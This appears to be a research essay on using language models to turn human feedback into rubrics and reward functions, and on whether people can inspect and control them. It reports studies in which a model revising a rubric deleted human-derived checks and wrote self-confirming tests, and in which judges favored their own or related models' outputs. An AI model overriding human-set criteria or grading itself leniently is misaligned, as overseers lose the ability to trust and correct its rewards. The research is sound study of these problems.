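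A verdict can also have full support and still be wrong for a particular person. Pan and colleagues applied their strict rule to 2,707 MultiPref comparisons. The results contradicted a rater's overall choice 0.6% of the time when the rule used that rater's own scores, and 28.8% of the time when it used the average scores of the other three raters. A judge's scores likewise stand in for the user's. Whether a draft "is concise" depends on who is reading it, so a judge can fill gaps when it scores the criteria as well as when it weighs them.

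### The case for good guesses

One reply is that the reason to use a language model is that it can guess well at what people leave unspecified. A person who had to specify every trade-off might as well write the reward function. Most people who say "too long" would be happy with a sensible limit, and a model trained on a great deal of human writing can often find one.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence for this from robotics. It studies a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The robot learns from short instructions and from demonstrations in which someone guides the arm. If the arm swings wide of the laptop and close to the person, the demonstrator may have cared about its distance from the laptop, its distance from the person, or both.

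The robot's view of the scene consists of 19 numbers, mostly positions and angles. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop," GPT-4o marks each number as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0). Training then adds a penalty when the learned reward reacts to an irrelevant number:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}\mid \ell)-r(s\mid \ell)\,\big|$$

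Here ℓ is the instruction, s is a moment in the movement, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same moment with random noise added to number j. If number j is relevant, 1 − m is zero, so there is no penalty.

When the user's instruction is vague, such as "Stay away," GPT-5 first compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. It then rewrites the instruction to explain the difference, for example as "Stay away from the table."

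The learned rewards identified the better of two movements up to 15% more often than rewards from a method that used only the instruction, and they needed up to 4.7 times less data. On a real robot arm, using GPT-4o's marks reduced the loss from choosing a worse movement by 45%, compared with 59% for perfect marks.

The language model guessed the meaning of vague instructions correctly 76% of the time. Random guessing would have been right between a third and a half of the time, since the test involved three objects and two directions (toward or away). But the reward model then trained on each rewritten instruction as if the user had said it, even when the guess was wrong. Hwang and colleagues also used the most accurate of five rounds of guesses for training, and a developer could not identify that round without already knowing what users meant.

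The harm from a wrong guess also depends on whether the data can correct it. Hwang and colleagues penalized the reward for using numbers that GPT-4o had marked irrelevant, so the data could still correct a wrong mark. When they deleted those numbers instead, wrong marks did much more harm, especially with many demonstrations.

These results count against the claim that gap-filling is bad in general, but they don't affect the fourth premise. A good guess and a bad one still look the same in the finished artifact. Hwang and colleagues suggest that future work add uncertainty estimates to the marks.

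### Treating the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) shows how a system could keep track of what it doesn't know. In the paper's example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects grass and dirt, so she rewards speed and penalizes grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the reward doesn't cover, and drives through it.

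Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the robot should treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, and interpret it in light of the situations she had in mind. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behavior in those situations:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,\big]\Big), \qquad \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)$$

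The weights Alice wrote are w̃, and the weights she wants are w*. M̃ is the environment she was thinking of, ξ is a path the robot would take there under her stated reward, and φ counts features of that path, such as squares of grass. β measures how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w*, given what she wrote.

There was no lava in M̃, so a reward that heavily penalizes lava would have led to the same paths as the one Alice wrote. Her reward is therefore no evidence about lava. It does rule out a love of grass, because a high reward for grass would have changed the paths.

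The robot must then act despite this uncertainty. In this invented example, the robot loses 1 point per step. A shortcut takes four steps, one of them across lava, and a detour takes eight. The robot considers three possible weights for lava equally likely.

| Route | Lava weight −10 | Lava weight 0 | Lava weight +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −14 | −4 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
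| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that takes Alice's reward literally uses a weight of 0 and picks the shortcut. A robot that averages over the possibilities does the same, because the average weight is also 0. Only a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning, and in simulation their robot entered lava less often than one that took the stated reward literally. It did so even when it had no lava detector and worked from raw sensor readings, though it did worse when a program first sorted the terrain into the known types.

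The same caution makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the better use of the uncertainty would be to ask the designer follow-up questions.

The writing assistant could treat a rubric as reliable only for the kind of request that prompted it. If the user complained about summaries of business proposals, the resulting rubric is poor evidence about how to summarize a medical consent form. The assistant could ask the user whether the same length limit applies before leaving out the rarer side effects.

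Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer's mistakes are independent of each other, and they leave systematic errors to future work. This assumption may not hold when the method is applied to an interpreting model, which may fill the same gap the same way every time. If a developer samples ten rubrics from the model and they agree, the agreement may come from this tendency rather than from the user's preference.

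Some newer methods do keep the uncertainty. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a range of possible reward functions from preference pairs and treats a wide range as a sign that the data don't determine which one is correct. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for ambiguous parts of reward code and refines them. It describes earlier work on rewards from language models as largely overlooking uncertainty. QuickLAP, however, has its model output a confidence value with each proposed change.

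### Reversing a user's choices

Changing the feedback is also a good way to find overrides. If reversing someone's choices leaves the output unchanged, the choices can't have determined it.

*Using Context Is Not Enough* ran this test in September 2026 on reward models that read a user's past choices before scoring new responses. The researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the history but left the responses unchanged. Only 14% of the previously correct predictions changed, even though the user now seemed to want the opposite.

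The models did use the history. On one dataset, including it raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97% for one model and from 50% to nearly 100% for another, but accuracy on new comparisons was only 53% and 52%. The researchers suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as recognizing which questions a user had asked before, without linking each label to its response. The models in effect overrode the user's feedback, but probably because they failed to read the labels, not because they had competing values.

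Their alternative writes each past choice into a small part of the model's weights, W:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} + \eta\, v\,(k_i^{+})^\top - \eta\, v\,(k_i^{-})^\top$$

The vectors k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, v is a direction linked to higher rewards, and η is the step size. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the update, so the update always depends on them. With this method, 78% of correct predictions changed after the swap, and accuracy on new comparisons in the same dataset rose to about 75%.

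Even a sensible reader might score below 100% on this test. The simulated users in two of the three datasets care about qualities such as helpfulness, so reversing their preferences produces users who prefer unhelpful answers, and a reader who saw those choices might suspect a labeling error. The models were also small, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Larger models can follow reversed preferences at least some of the time, as GPT-4o did when Findeis and colleagues gave it principles extracted from reversed choices.

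### Values inherited from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model further on preference pairs. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the original model remains after this training. They asked reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer. Earlier work that prompted the study included two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preferences. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love," and the one built on Meta's Llama gave them to versions of "Freedom."

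In the new study, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading public reward models on 54 versions of the question. They used a word list from psychology that separates agency (words like "success" and "ability") from communion (words like "love" and "family"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), which researchers usually call a small to medium effect. The difference also appeared in how likely the original language models were to produce these words, before any preference training.

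These ten models had different training histories, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own, using identical data and settings for each base model. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. They then varied the amount of data from a second source and estimated that it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference. That amount did not close the gap between either model and Alibaba's Qwen. Two public models trained on more than 630,000 pairs also differed strongly, though their training method is designed to preserve more of the base model.

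Much of this difference may come from the base models filling gaps in the data rather than overriding it, since few preference pairs are about whether love is greater than freedom. But training moved the two models closer together, raising Gemma's scores for agency words and Llama's for communion words. The data therefore contained some information on the question, and the base models' leanings partly persisted despite it. Because both models learned from the same people's choices, the remaining difference can't have come from those people.

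Christian and colleagues mostly tested one-word answers and did not train policies with the reward models, so the effect is less certain for longer responses. If it carries over, it matters most for reward models adapted to a single user. One user will never supply 100,000 comparisons, so the reward model will probably keep most of its starting tendencies on anything the user doesn't mention.

### Minority views in summaries of opinion

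An interpreting model that condenses feedback from many people has to leave some of it out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) studied whose views are left out. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions, and had 18 language models summarize them. A small model trained on human ratings then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

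The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two of the questions and identified minority views in two ways. They asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. They also used a program that converted the opinions into lists of numbers reflecting their meaning and flagged those with few close neighbors among opinions from the same side or topic. One flagged opinion was that tariffs were good because they restart public conversations about race.

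| Question | Gap for people who felt in the minority | Gap for unusual opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of US tariff policy | Up to 0.08 | 0.03 |
| How AI has changed your life | About 0.02 | 0.04 |

The gap is how much lower minority opinions scored than the rest. With the second method, it averaged 0.036 across all ten questions and was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model. Randomly chosen groups of the same size had a gap of only 0.001. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07 in overall quality. The two methods picked out mostly different people, with an overlap below 10%. People who felt they were in the minority often wrote something common, such as being unsure about tariffs.

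The study doesn't define how large a gap would be fair. Some gap is unavoidable, because a summary of 1,000 opinions can't give a view held by one person as much space as a view held by 300. The scoring model is also only moderately accurate, with a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings. It may give unusual opinions lower scores even when the summary covers them, and the comparison with random groups wouldn't reveal this.

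The order of the opinions made no consistent difference in the two models the researchers checked. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) found that order did matter in summaries of 50 European Parliament debates. Most of the five models tested represented speakers from the middle of a debate less accurately than those who spoke first or last. Two small models left out many of the middle speakers, while GPT-5 was the least affected. The results may differ because the material does. If a model skips a short opinion, its content may still be included because someone else wrote nearly the same thing, whereas a debate summary has to attribute each position to a named speaker.

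Both studies tested summaries of opinion, and neither trained a policy on the results. Training could make the effect larger, because a policy trained on a rubric gets no reward for serving a preference that the rubric lacks, however many people hold it. Someone reading a summary can still wonder what is missing.

### Summarizing in stages

Breaking the task into steps reduced the order effect in the parliamentary debates, but telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not. In the version that worked best, a model first summarized each speech separately, using a fixed template for the issue, position, argument and proposal. It then combined the issues, positions, arguments and proposals from all the speeches, each as a separate group, before writing the final summary. Because the model first processes each speech on its own, a speech's place in the debate matters less. The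 method did not remove the other differences that Cunningham and colleagues found, which favored English speakers and left-of-center parties.

A developer who wants a rubric from thousands of complaints could likewise list each user's wishes before merging any of them. Omissions would then be easier to trace, because the developer could compare the rubric with each user's list.

The merging step can still override some people's views. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) uses a program for that step instead of a language model. For film reviews, a model extracts each critic's view of aspects such as the plot and the acting. The program then finds the overall verdict that disagrees least with the critics, and a model puts it into words. Another language model scored how well the summaries covered the range of opinions.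 With a small Llama model, summaries scored 6.9 out of 10 when the program did the merging and 1.5 when the model did. GPT-5's summaries scored slightly lower with the program (6.9 against 7.0), and their score for showing where critics disagreed fell from 6.7 to 5.1.

The result depends heavily on how the program measures disagreement. If it only counts the people who disagree, and 70 users want short summaries while 30 want long ones, the result will be short summaries. The 30 users don't get what they want, which might also have happened with a language model, but the developer has a record of the count and can choose a different rule.

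## Whether a readable reward keeps people in control

People can easily inspect and change a rule that counts users' wishes, but not a reward model's weights. Christian and colleagues had to score an entire vocabulary to find the value biases that reward models inherit from their base models.

Reward code, preference summaries and rubrics are text, so people can read them, dispute a line and change it. If a rubric limits business summaries to 300 words and a user says that is too few, the developer can change the number without collecting new comparisons. Outsiders such as auditors can also object. According to Tkachenko and colleagues, editing a draft rubric is much faster than writing one from scratch.

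For this to give people control over what a policy learns, four things must be true:

1. People read the artifact.
2. They can tell whether it is right.
3. The text determines the reward.
4. Their edits change the reward as they intended.

Each can fail while the others hold. A team could correct every line of a rubric and then use a judge that ignores it.

### Who reads the artifact

People do read drafts when reviewing them is their job. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), developers revised 50 model-written rubrics for judging bug fixes. The median revision changed about 14% of the draft, and no rubric needed a complete rewrite. In nine rubrics, the developers removed factual errors, such as a wrong explanation of the bug's cause.

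People may not keep reading the criteria, though. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) tested Attune, a system that scores records such as essays or patient notes and displays the criteria and rules behind the scores. Eight experts in health care, law, education and AI evaluation each used it for 35 to 40 minutes. They checked the criteria near the start and rarely went back to them, although they kept adjusting the scores in other ways.

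Length also matters. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), one participant would read a scoring function of about ten lines but judge a longer one by its results.

Training can require far more text than anyone will read. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. For each published paper it read, another model wrote a research goal and a ten-item rubric. The machine learning portion of the training data has 6,872 goals, with almost 69,000 criteria in total. At five minutes per rubric, one person would need about 570 hours to read them all. Human experts reviewed the rubrics for 100 test goals. Reviewing a sample like this can show whether the rubrics are good on average, but it doesn't let anyone correct bad rubrics outside the sample.

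People outside a team may never see its reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers and found that only one fully described its reward function and related settings. The researchers had to write to the authors for the missing details.

### Criteria that change during grading

Reading a rubric carefully helps only if the reader knows what it should contain. Shankar and colleagues studied this with EvalGen, a tool that helps people build automatic checks for a language model's outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and then writes several versions of a check for each one, either as code or as a prompt for a judge model. Meanwhile, the user marks sample outputs as good or bad. EvalGen keeps the versions that best match those marks.

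Nine practitioners who had built products on language models each used the tool for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. Most checked the outputs of a model that extracted the names of well-known people and organizations from 100 tweets. Eight were pleased with the suggested criteria, but grading changed what many of the practitioners wanted.

People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria partly by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five participants wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output, and five reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two participants, for instance, first rejected any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. Several participants went back and changed earlier grades.

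The same words also meant different things to different people. Every participant had a criterion against hashtags. When a tweet contained "#Nike," one participant didn't want Nike extracted at all, while another wanted the name without the symbol. Both got the same code, which checked only for the symbol. At the end, participants rated how well the checks matched their grades. The median rating was 4 out of 7, with a range of 1 to 6.

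Later studies found similar behavior. Before building Attune, Chopra and colleagues watched 12 practitioners refine a scoring prompt, and the practitioners discovered criteria as they looked at outputs. Three of the researchers had also worked on EvalGen, so this is not a fully independent replication. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts clarified wording and adjusted scales after comparing a chatbot's answers with a judge's scores. Participants in *iRULER* (2026) also refined their rubrics while using them to revise essays, though one described the strain of evaluating the rubric and the essay at the same time.

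These studies are all small, and they describe how people work without measuring whether the later criteria are better. But they suggest that a user's approval of a rubric is weak evidence that it is right if the user hasn't yet seen what it rewards. A user might approve "States the main risks," then see a summary that lists each risk in a single word and realize they also wanted to know how likely each one is.

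Seeing results can also give users false confidence. Three of Attune's users added a criterion of their own and found that it applied to none of the records. This reassured them that the system's original list was complete. But they would have seen the same result if the system had misinterpreted the new criterion.

### How experts misjudge reward functions

Reward code is precise, so we might expect a trained reader to catch its mistakes. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how well 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, could write it. Each had an hour to write a reward for an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The goal was for the agent to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, and it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Participants could train agents and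 revise the reward as often as time allowed.

The reward consisted of just four numbers. One participant chose these:

| Agent's state | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

An agent that maximizes this reward stays at the water and never eats, even though the numbers look sensible. The best state gets the most reward and the worst gets the least.

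A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water and the agent doesn't get thirsty while it keeps drinking. Staying at the water for 28 steps earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4. On a fairly lucky trip of the same length, the agent walks nine steps to the food without getting thirsty, eats for ten steps, then gets thirsty and walks nine steps back. The trip earns 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7.

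Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward that favored the wrong behavior in at least one layout of the grid, although 25 of the rewards worked when the food and water were in neighboring corners. The main cause was that 83% of participants ranked the states by how good they seemed. Only 30% mentioned the total reward over time, which is what reinforcement learning maximizes.

Trial and error caused a second problem. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had tried a different reward that did much better with at least one of three standard learning algorithms. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, because the final reward suited the participant's own setup but not others. In a separate test of 107 participant-written rewards, a reward's rank under one algorithm was mostly unrelated to its rank under another. A reader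 therefore can't tell from a reward's code alone how well it will train a policy.

Booth and colleagues studied only one simple task, and their participants wrote reward functions instead of reviewing ones written by a model. Reviewing might be easier, but the practitioners in the study by Muslimani and colleagues often picked the worse of two reward functions until they also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

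### Does the judge follow the rubric?

Reward code determines the reward directly, but a rubric needs a judge, and the judge may not follow it. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, provide the best evidence that the rubric's text matters. They had Claude models grade 72 reports on security problems in invented cloud systems. Twenty-four reports were correct, and the other 48 each had one planted flaw. A report passed only if the judge answered yes to every question in the rubric.

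When graded with a researcher's rubric of six questions per system, 96% of the correct reports passed, compared with 4% under a rubric of 12 questions written by Claude Opus 5.5. Every flawed report failed under both rubrics. Switching between three Claude judges changed these pass rates by only a few percentage points. Correct reports failed the model-written rubric mostly because it required things the task didn't, such as advice on fixing the problem. Someone who knew the task could have found this mistake by reading the rubric.

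However, whether a report passes also depends on how many "no" answers the rule allows. With another model-written rubric, allowing one "no" raised the pass rate for correct reports from 6% to 69%. The choice of judge also mattered much more when judges scored reports from 1 to 5 on general qualities. When passing required a 5, Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 13% of the correct reports and Opus passed 79%.

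Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, found another weakness of numbered scales. They reversed the numbers without changing what the levels meant, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent." A judge that follows the words should give a 1 where it previously gave a 5. To compare the two sets of scores, they converted each reversed score s to 6 − s on a five-point scale, or 11 − s on a ten-point scale.

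Judges don't always repeat their own scores, even with identical instructions, so Kim and colleagues measured the extra disagreement:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{floor}} - A_{\text{flip}}$$

A_floor is how often a judge gives the same score twice on the original scale, and A_flip is how often its original and converted scores match. The table shows results for four of the seven judges on SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries.

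| Judge | Same score when repeated | Same score when reversed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 65% | 25 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98% | 81% | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 78% | 3 |

Reversal lowered agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks, and made no difference in the other. Agreement fell by more than two points in 30 combinations, and in 25 of those the drop was also statistically significant. The largest drop, 33 points, was for Gemma on a ten-point scale.

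Reversing a rating scale can therefore change a reward, even though the reversal means nothing to a reader. Most scores did not change, though, and the effect was often small. Averaging the scores from both directions makes the result depend less on either one, and yes-or-no criteria have no scale to reverse.

Reversing a criterion's meaning is a stricter test. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the criteria for 1,000 health conversations and expected the judge to reverse its verdicts. It reversed them for only 17% of answers from one model and 32% from another. But the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and another small model wrote the reversed criteria. Some answers may also fail both versions of a criterion. For example, an answer that gives no dose satisfies neither "states the correct dose" nor "states a wrong dose."

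In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked answers to medical questions with and without a rubric. The two rankings agreed on 91.5% of pairs. The judges may have largely ignored the rubric, or its five criteria may describe what they already look for. Only a rubric that conflicts with a judge's usual preferences can distinguish these explanations. Such conflicts matter most to users with unusual tastes.

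A judge that follows the text may still interpret it differently from an expert, even if the expert agrees with what the rubric contains. In the study by Goel and colleagues, experts rated 84% of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan. But when they compared whole plans, their consensus agreed only modestly with that of three frontier models (Cohen's kappa of 0.30). The experts also counted an item as satisfied if the plan addressed it even imperfectly, while the model grader had instructions to fail an item if that part of the plan violated any of seven general guidelines.

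### Whether edits work and last

Users often find it hard to predict what their edits will do. In the first study by Chopra and colleagues, one participant wanted a local change but "the LLM re-scored everything," while another wanted a broad change but the edit barely affected any scores. Attune addresses this by turning edits into fixed constraints on the scores. The researchers compared it with an ordinary scoring prompt before and after adding each dataset's written scoring rules. The table shows how often the scores exactly matched human ones.

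| Task | Prompt, before rules | Prompt, after rules | Attune, before rules | Attune, after rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury severity | 36% | 78% | 60% | 86% |
| Essay persuasiveness | 12% | 41% | 18% | 58% |
| Product relevance | 54% | 56% | 56% | 62% |

Attune was more accurate after the edit on all three tasks. But the ordinary prompt also improved on each task, and on injury severity it gained 42 points, compared with Attune's 26. Written rules can therefore have an effect without a specialized method, at least on average. The results don't show whether any single edit does what its author wanted.

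The next revision may remove an edit that works. Asgari and colleagues gave 36 reports with correct pass-or-fail labels to Claude Opus and let it revise a model-written rubric. The share of correct reports that passed rose from 6% to more than 80%. The new rubric also included a check for whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system, which caught omissions that nobody had planned for.

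They then had models review the rubric for gaps and ambiguities over four rounds, without seeing the labels. Opus deleted the question about other weaknesses for nearly every system, in one case calling it "vague." The share of unplanned omissions caught fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in another. When Opus reviewed the researcher's rubric instead, it added requirements until only 6% to 11% of correct reports passed, down from 97%.

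The model's own tests didn't reveal such problems. In an earlier experiment, Opus wrote test reports and the verdicts it expected, and the judge agreed with at least 71 of the 72 verdicts in every round. The rubric still failed 94% of correct reports, because Opus had written the test reports to the same mistaken standard. Asgari and colleagues recommend recording where each question came from and preventing models from changing any that came from people or their labels.

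Editing a rubric can change a judge's scores immediately, but it changes the policy only after further training. None of these editing experiments trained a policy afterward, so they show that people can control the grading but don't test whether people can control the policy's behavior this way.

### When one model family fills several roles

A developer can use one model family to write the rubric, apply it and learn from the resulting scores. This is inexpensive, but no step independently checks the others. Suppose the rubric writer, the judge and a reviewer each miss a certain kind of fault half the time. All three miss it 12.5% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 50% of the time if they always miss it together.

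Goel and colleagues combined two of these roles. They trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans and used a frozen copy of it to grade them, although models from other families wrote and selected the rubrics. The copy's scores rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps they began to diverge from those of a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, so the researchers used the model from step 100.

Self-grading improved the plans as a whole but still let them become needlessly complicated. During training, the copy's grades of the plans on cost and effort improved while Claude's got worse. The human experts preferred the trained model's plans overall in 70% of comparisons, but found them more feasible than the original model's in only 36%.

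Judges also tend to favor their own outputs and those of models in the same family. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on criteria that a program could check. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models from their own families.

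Using models from several companies only partly helps. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models from three companies with Jev, a model that gives a probability for each possible verdict without an explanation. Where Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the mistakes had been independent. "Wrong" means different from the human label, and some of the disagreement may come from human raters following conventions that the rubric doesn't state. Even so, a literal reading shared by all the models would be a problem for someone who wants what those raters had in mind.

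These experiments show biased judging, drifting rubrics and inflated self-grades separately, so it is an inference that the problems compound when one model family fills every role. Asgari and colleagues suggest that a policy could then earn reward for agreeing with its own family, but they didn't train a policy to test this. Researchers could do so by training the same policy twice, once with its own family in every role and once with a mixture of families, and having people judge both versions.

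### Comparison with human labels

Defenders of written artifacts can reply that human labeling is also opaque and inconsistent. A preference pair doesn't record why someone chose one response, and people often disagree. Rao and Callison-Burch examined six datasets and found that individual raters matched the rounded average of the others between 51% and 73% of the time. Human standards also change over time. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) found that people's ratings of research ideas changed between two rounds, so a system tuned to the first round may not do as well in the second.

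The reply doesn't establish that people control a readable reward. It is right that human labels are not a perfect standard, and Booth and colleagues' results suggest that people might not write better rewards than a model does. But the kind of error also matters, because more labels tend to cancel out random disagreements between raters but don't remove a mistake that every copy of a judge makes, or some biases that people share, such as a possible preference for longer answers.

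Feeling in control is not enough evidence. Attune's users gave their sense of control an average of 4 out of 5, but the study had no comparison group and trained no policy. A better experiment would give people the same amount of time and randomly assign them to one of three tasks:

- Choose between pairs of responses, which then train a reward model.
- Read and edit a model-written rubric.
- Grade some responses first, then edit the rubric.

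The researchers would train one policy from each person's feedback and another from the unedited rubric. Each person would then compare the policies' responses to new requests without knowing which policy produced which, and would repeat the comparison some weeks later in case their criteria had changed.

Planting known mistakes in some of the rubrics would show whether people notice them. *Evalet* (2025) describes a way to test whether the corrections work. After participants edited a judge's criteria, the researchers ran the judge with the new criteria three times on each of ten outputs where it was known to make mistakes, and counted how often the mistake was gone. Researchers could do the same count for the trained policies.

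If people preferred the policies trained on edited rubrics to both alternatives, that would be good evidence that readable rewards give them control. If editing made no difference, the rubric might still be a useful reward, but people would not be controlling the policy by editing it.

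## How to check a translation

Reading the artifact catches some mistakes, such as a rubric that requires things the task doesn't need. It can't reveal that the interpreting model ignored half of the feedback, or show what a policy will do to earn the reward. Other tests can, although each misses some mistakes.

### Predicting choices the model hasn't seen

The most common test checks whether an artifact contains enough information to predict people's choices. The developer sets aside some of the human choices before the interpreting model sees any feedback. A judge later reads the artifact, without the original feedback, and predicts the held-out choices.

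A translation has to be checked against choices that were not used to produce it. The filter that Liu and colleagues used for OpenRubrics keeps a rubric if it reproduces the choices it was derived from, so it tests consistency, not prediction. A method can match the choices it was trained on much better than it predicts new ones. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of learning a separate reward function for each user. On Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries, an existing method called LoRe matched 99.5% of the choices it was trained on and 61% of new ones. The paper's own method matched 72.5% of the training choices and 67% of new ones.

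A score like 67% means little without a lower and an upper reference point. The lower one is the score without the artifact. Here, an off-the-shelf reward model that had no information about these users predicted 64% of the new choices, so the better method added three percentage points.

The upper one depends on how consistent people are. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that one person in the PRISM dataset rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Suppose someone who sees the same pairs twice makes the same choice 80% of the time. If their slips are random and happen at rate e, then

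$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.8$$

which gives an e of about 0.11. Even a perfect translation would match only 89% of this person's choices.

High accuracy can also come from the judge instead of the artifact. Pan and colleagues point out that a judge can agree with a person even when the rubric doesn't determine which response is better. Scoring the judge without the artifact shows this on average. Their test detects it in individual pairs by checking whether every allowed weighting of the rubric's criteria favors the same response.

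People's choices may reflect things they wouldn't defend as goals. *JudgmentBench* (2026) built outputs with a known order of quality, and people tended to choose the better ones. It then rewrote the worse outputs in 300 comparisons to reverse which one was longer, and estimated that about 66% of the preference for better outputs was associated with length. An artifact that rewarded only length would have predicted many of those choices.

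### Planting a known preference

An artifact may lack a preference because the person never expressed it or because the interpreting model missed it. To tell these apart, researchers can invent a user with a known preference, generate feedback from that user, and look for the preference in the artifact. Nam and colleagues, for example, simulated cat and dog lovers.

Eldagla and colleagues needed such a test because, in both PRISM and Community Alignment, a person's own learned reward function predicted their choices no better than that of another person chosen at random. Either these people differed very little, or the method couldn't detect their differences.

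The researchers therefore created 60 artificial users with opposing tastes. In one run, a single shared reward function predicted 52% of these users' choices, while their own reward functions predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own function was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. Eldagla and colleagues also planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, which raised accuracy on new choices from 54% to 83%, so the method can find a preference with as little data per person as PRISM contains.

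That still doesn't mean the people in these datasets all want the same thing, because real preferences may be weaker or less tidy than the planted ones. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that most people in Community Alignment preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Adjusting for this difference improved predictions slightly. The two studies used different samples and methods, so they don't strictly conflict, but a search for differences of every kind can apparently miss one that a narrower search finds.

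The planted preferences should range in strength from "never uses a bulleted list" to a slight leaning, so that the test can record the weakest one the interpreting model recovers. Some artificial users should have no special preference, to show how often the model reports one that isn't there. The planted preferences should also be hard to guess, unlike the ordinary ones in the test by Findeis and colleagues.

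Recovery rates would probably be lower with real users than in this test. Invented users are consistent, and if a language model writes their complaints, it may phrase them in ways that another language model can easily interpret.

### Changing the feedback

Swapping the labels in users' histories showed that some reward models barely depended on them. A developer can test an artifact in the same way, by changing one thing in the feedback and running the interpreting model again. Deleting a remark should remove whatever was based on it, while rewording a remark should change nothing important. Running the model twice on the same feedback shows how much of the difference is random.

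A similar test works on judges. Bagaria and colleagues reversed criteria, and they also had a model write two answers for each of 493 health conversations, one that met a criterion and one that violated it. Their small judge's verdict changed as expected between the two answers in only 37.7% of the pairs, though some answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended.

A reward model may be right to react to a change in a response, so it helps to know how people react to the same change. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a language model rewrote responses to exaggerate one suspect feature at a time. The researchers measured how often a reward model preferred the exaggerated version, and how far its preferences differed from those of a human majority on 100 examples per feature.

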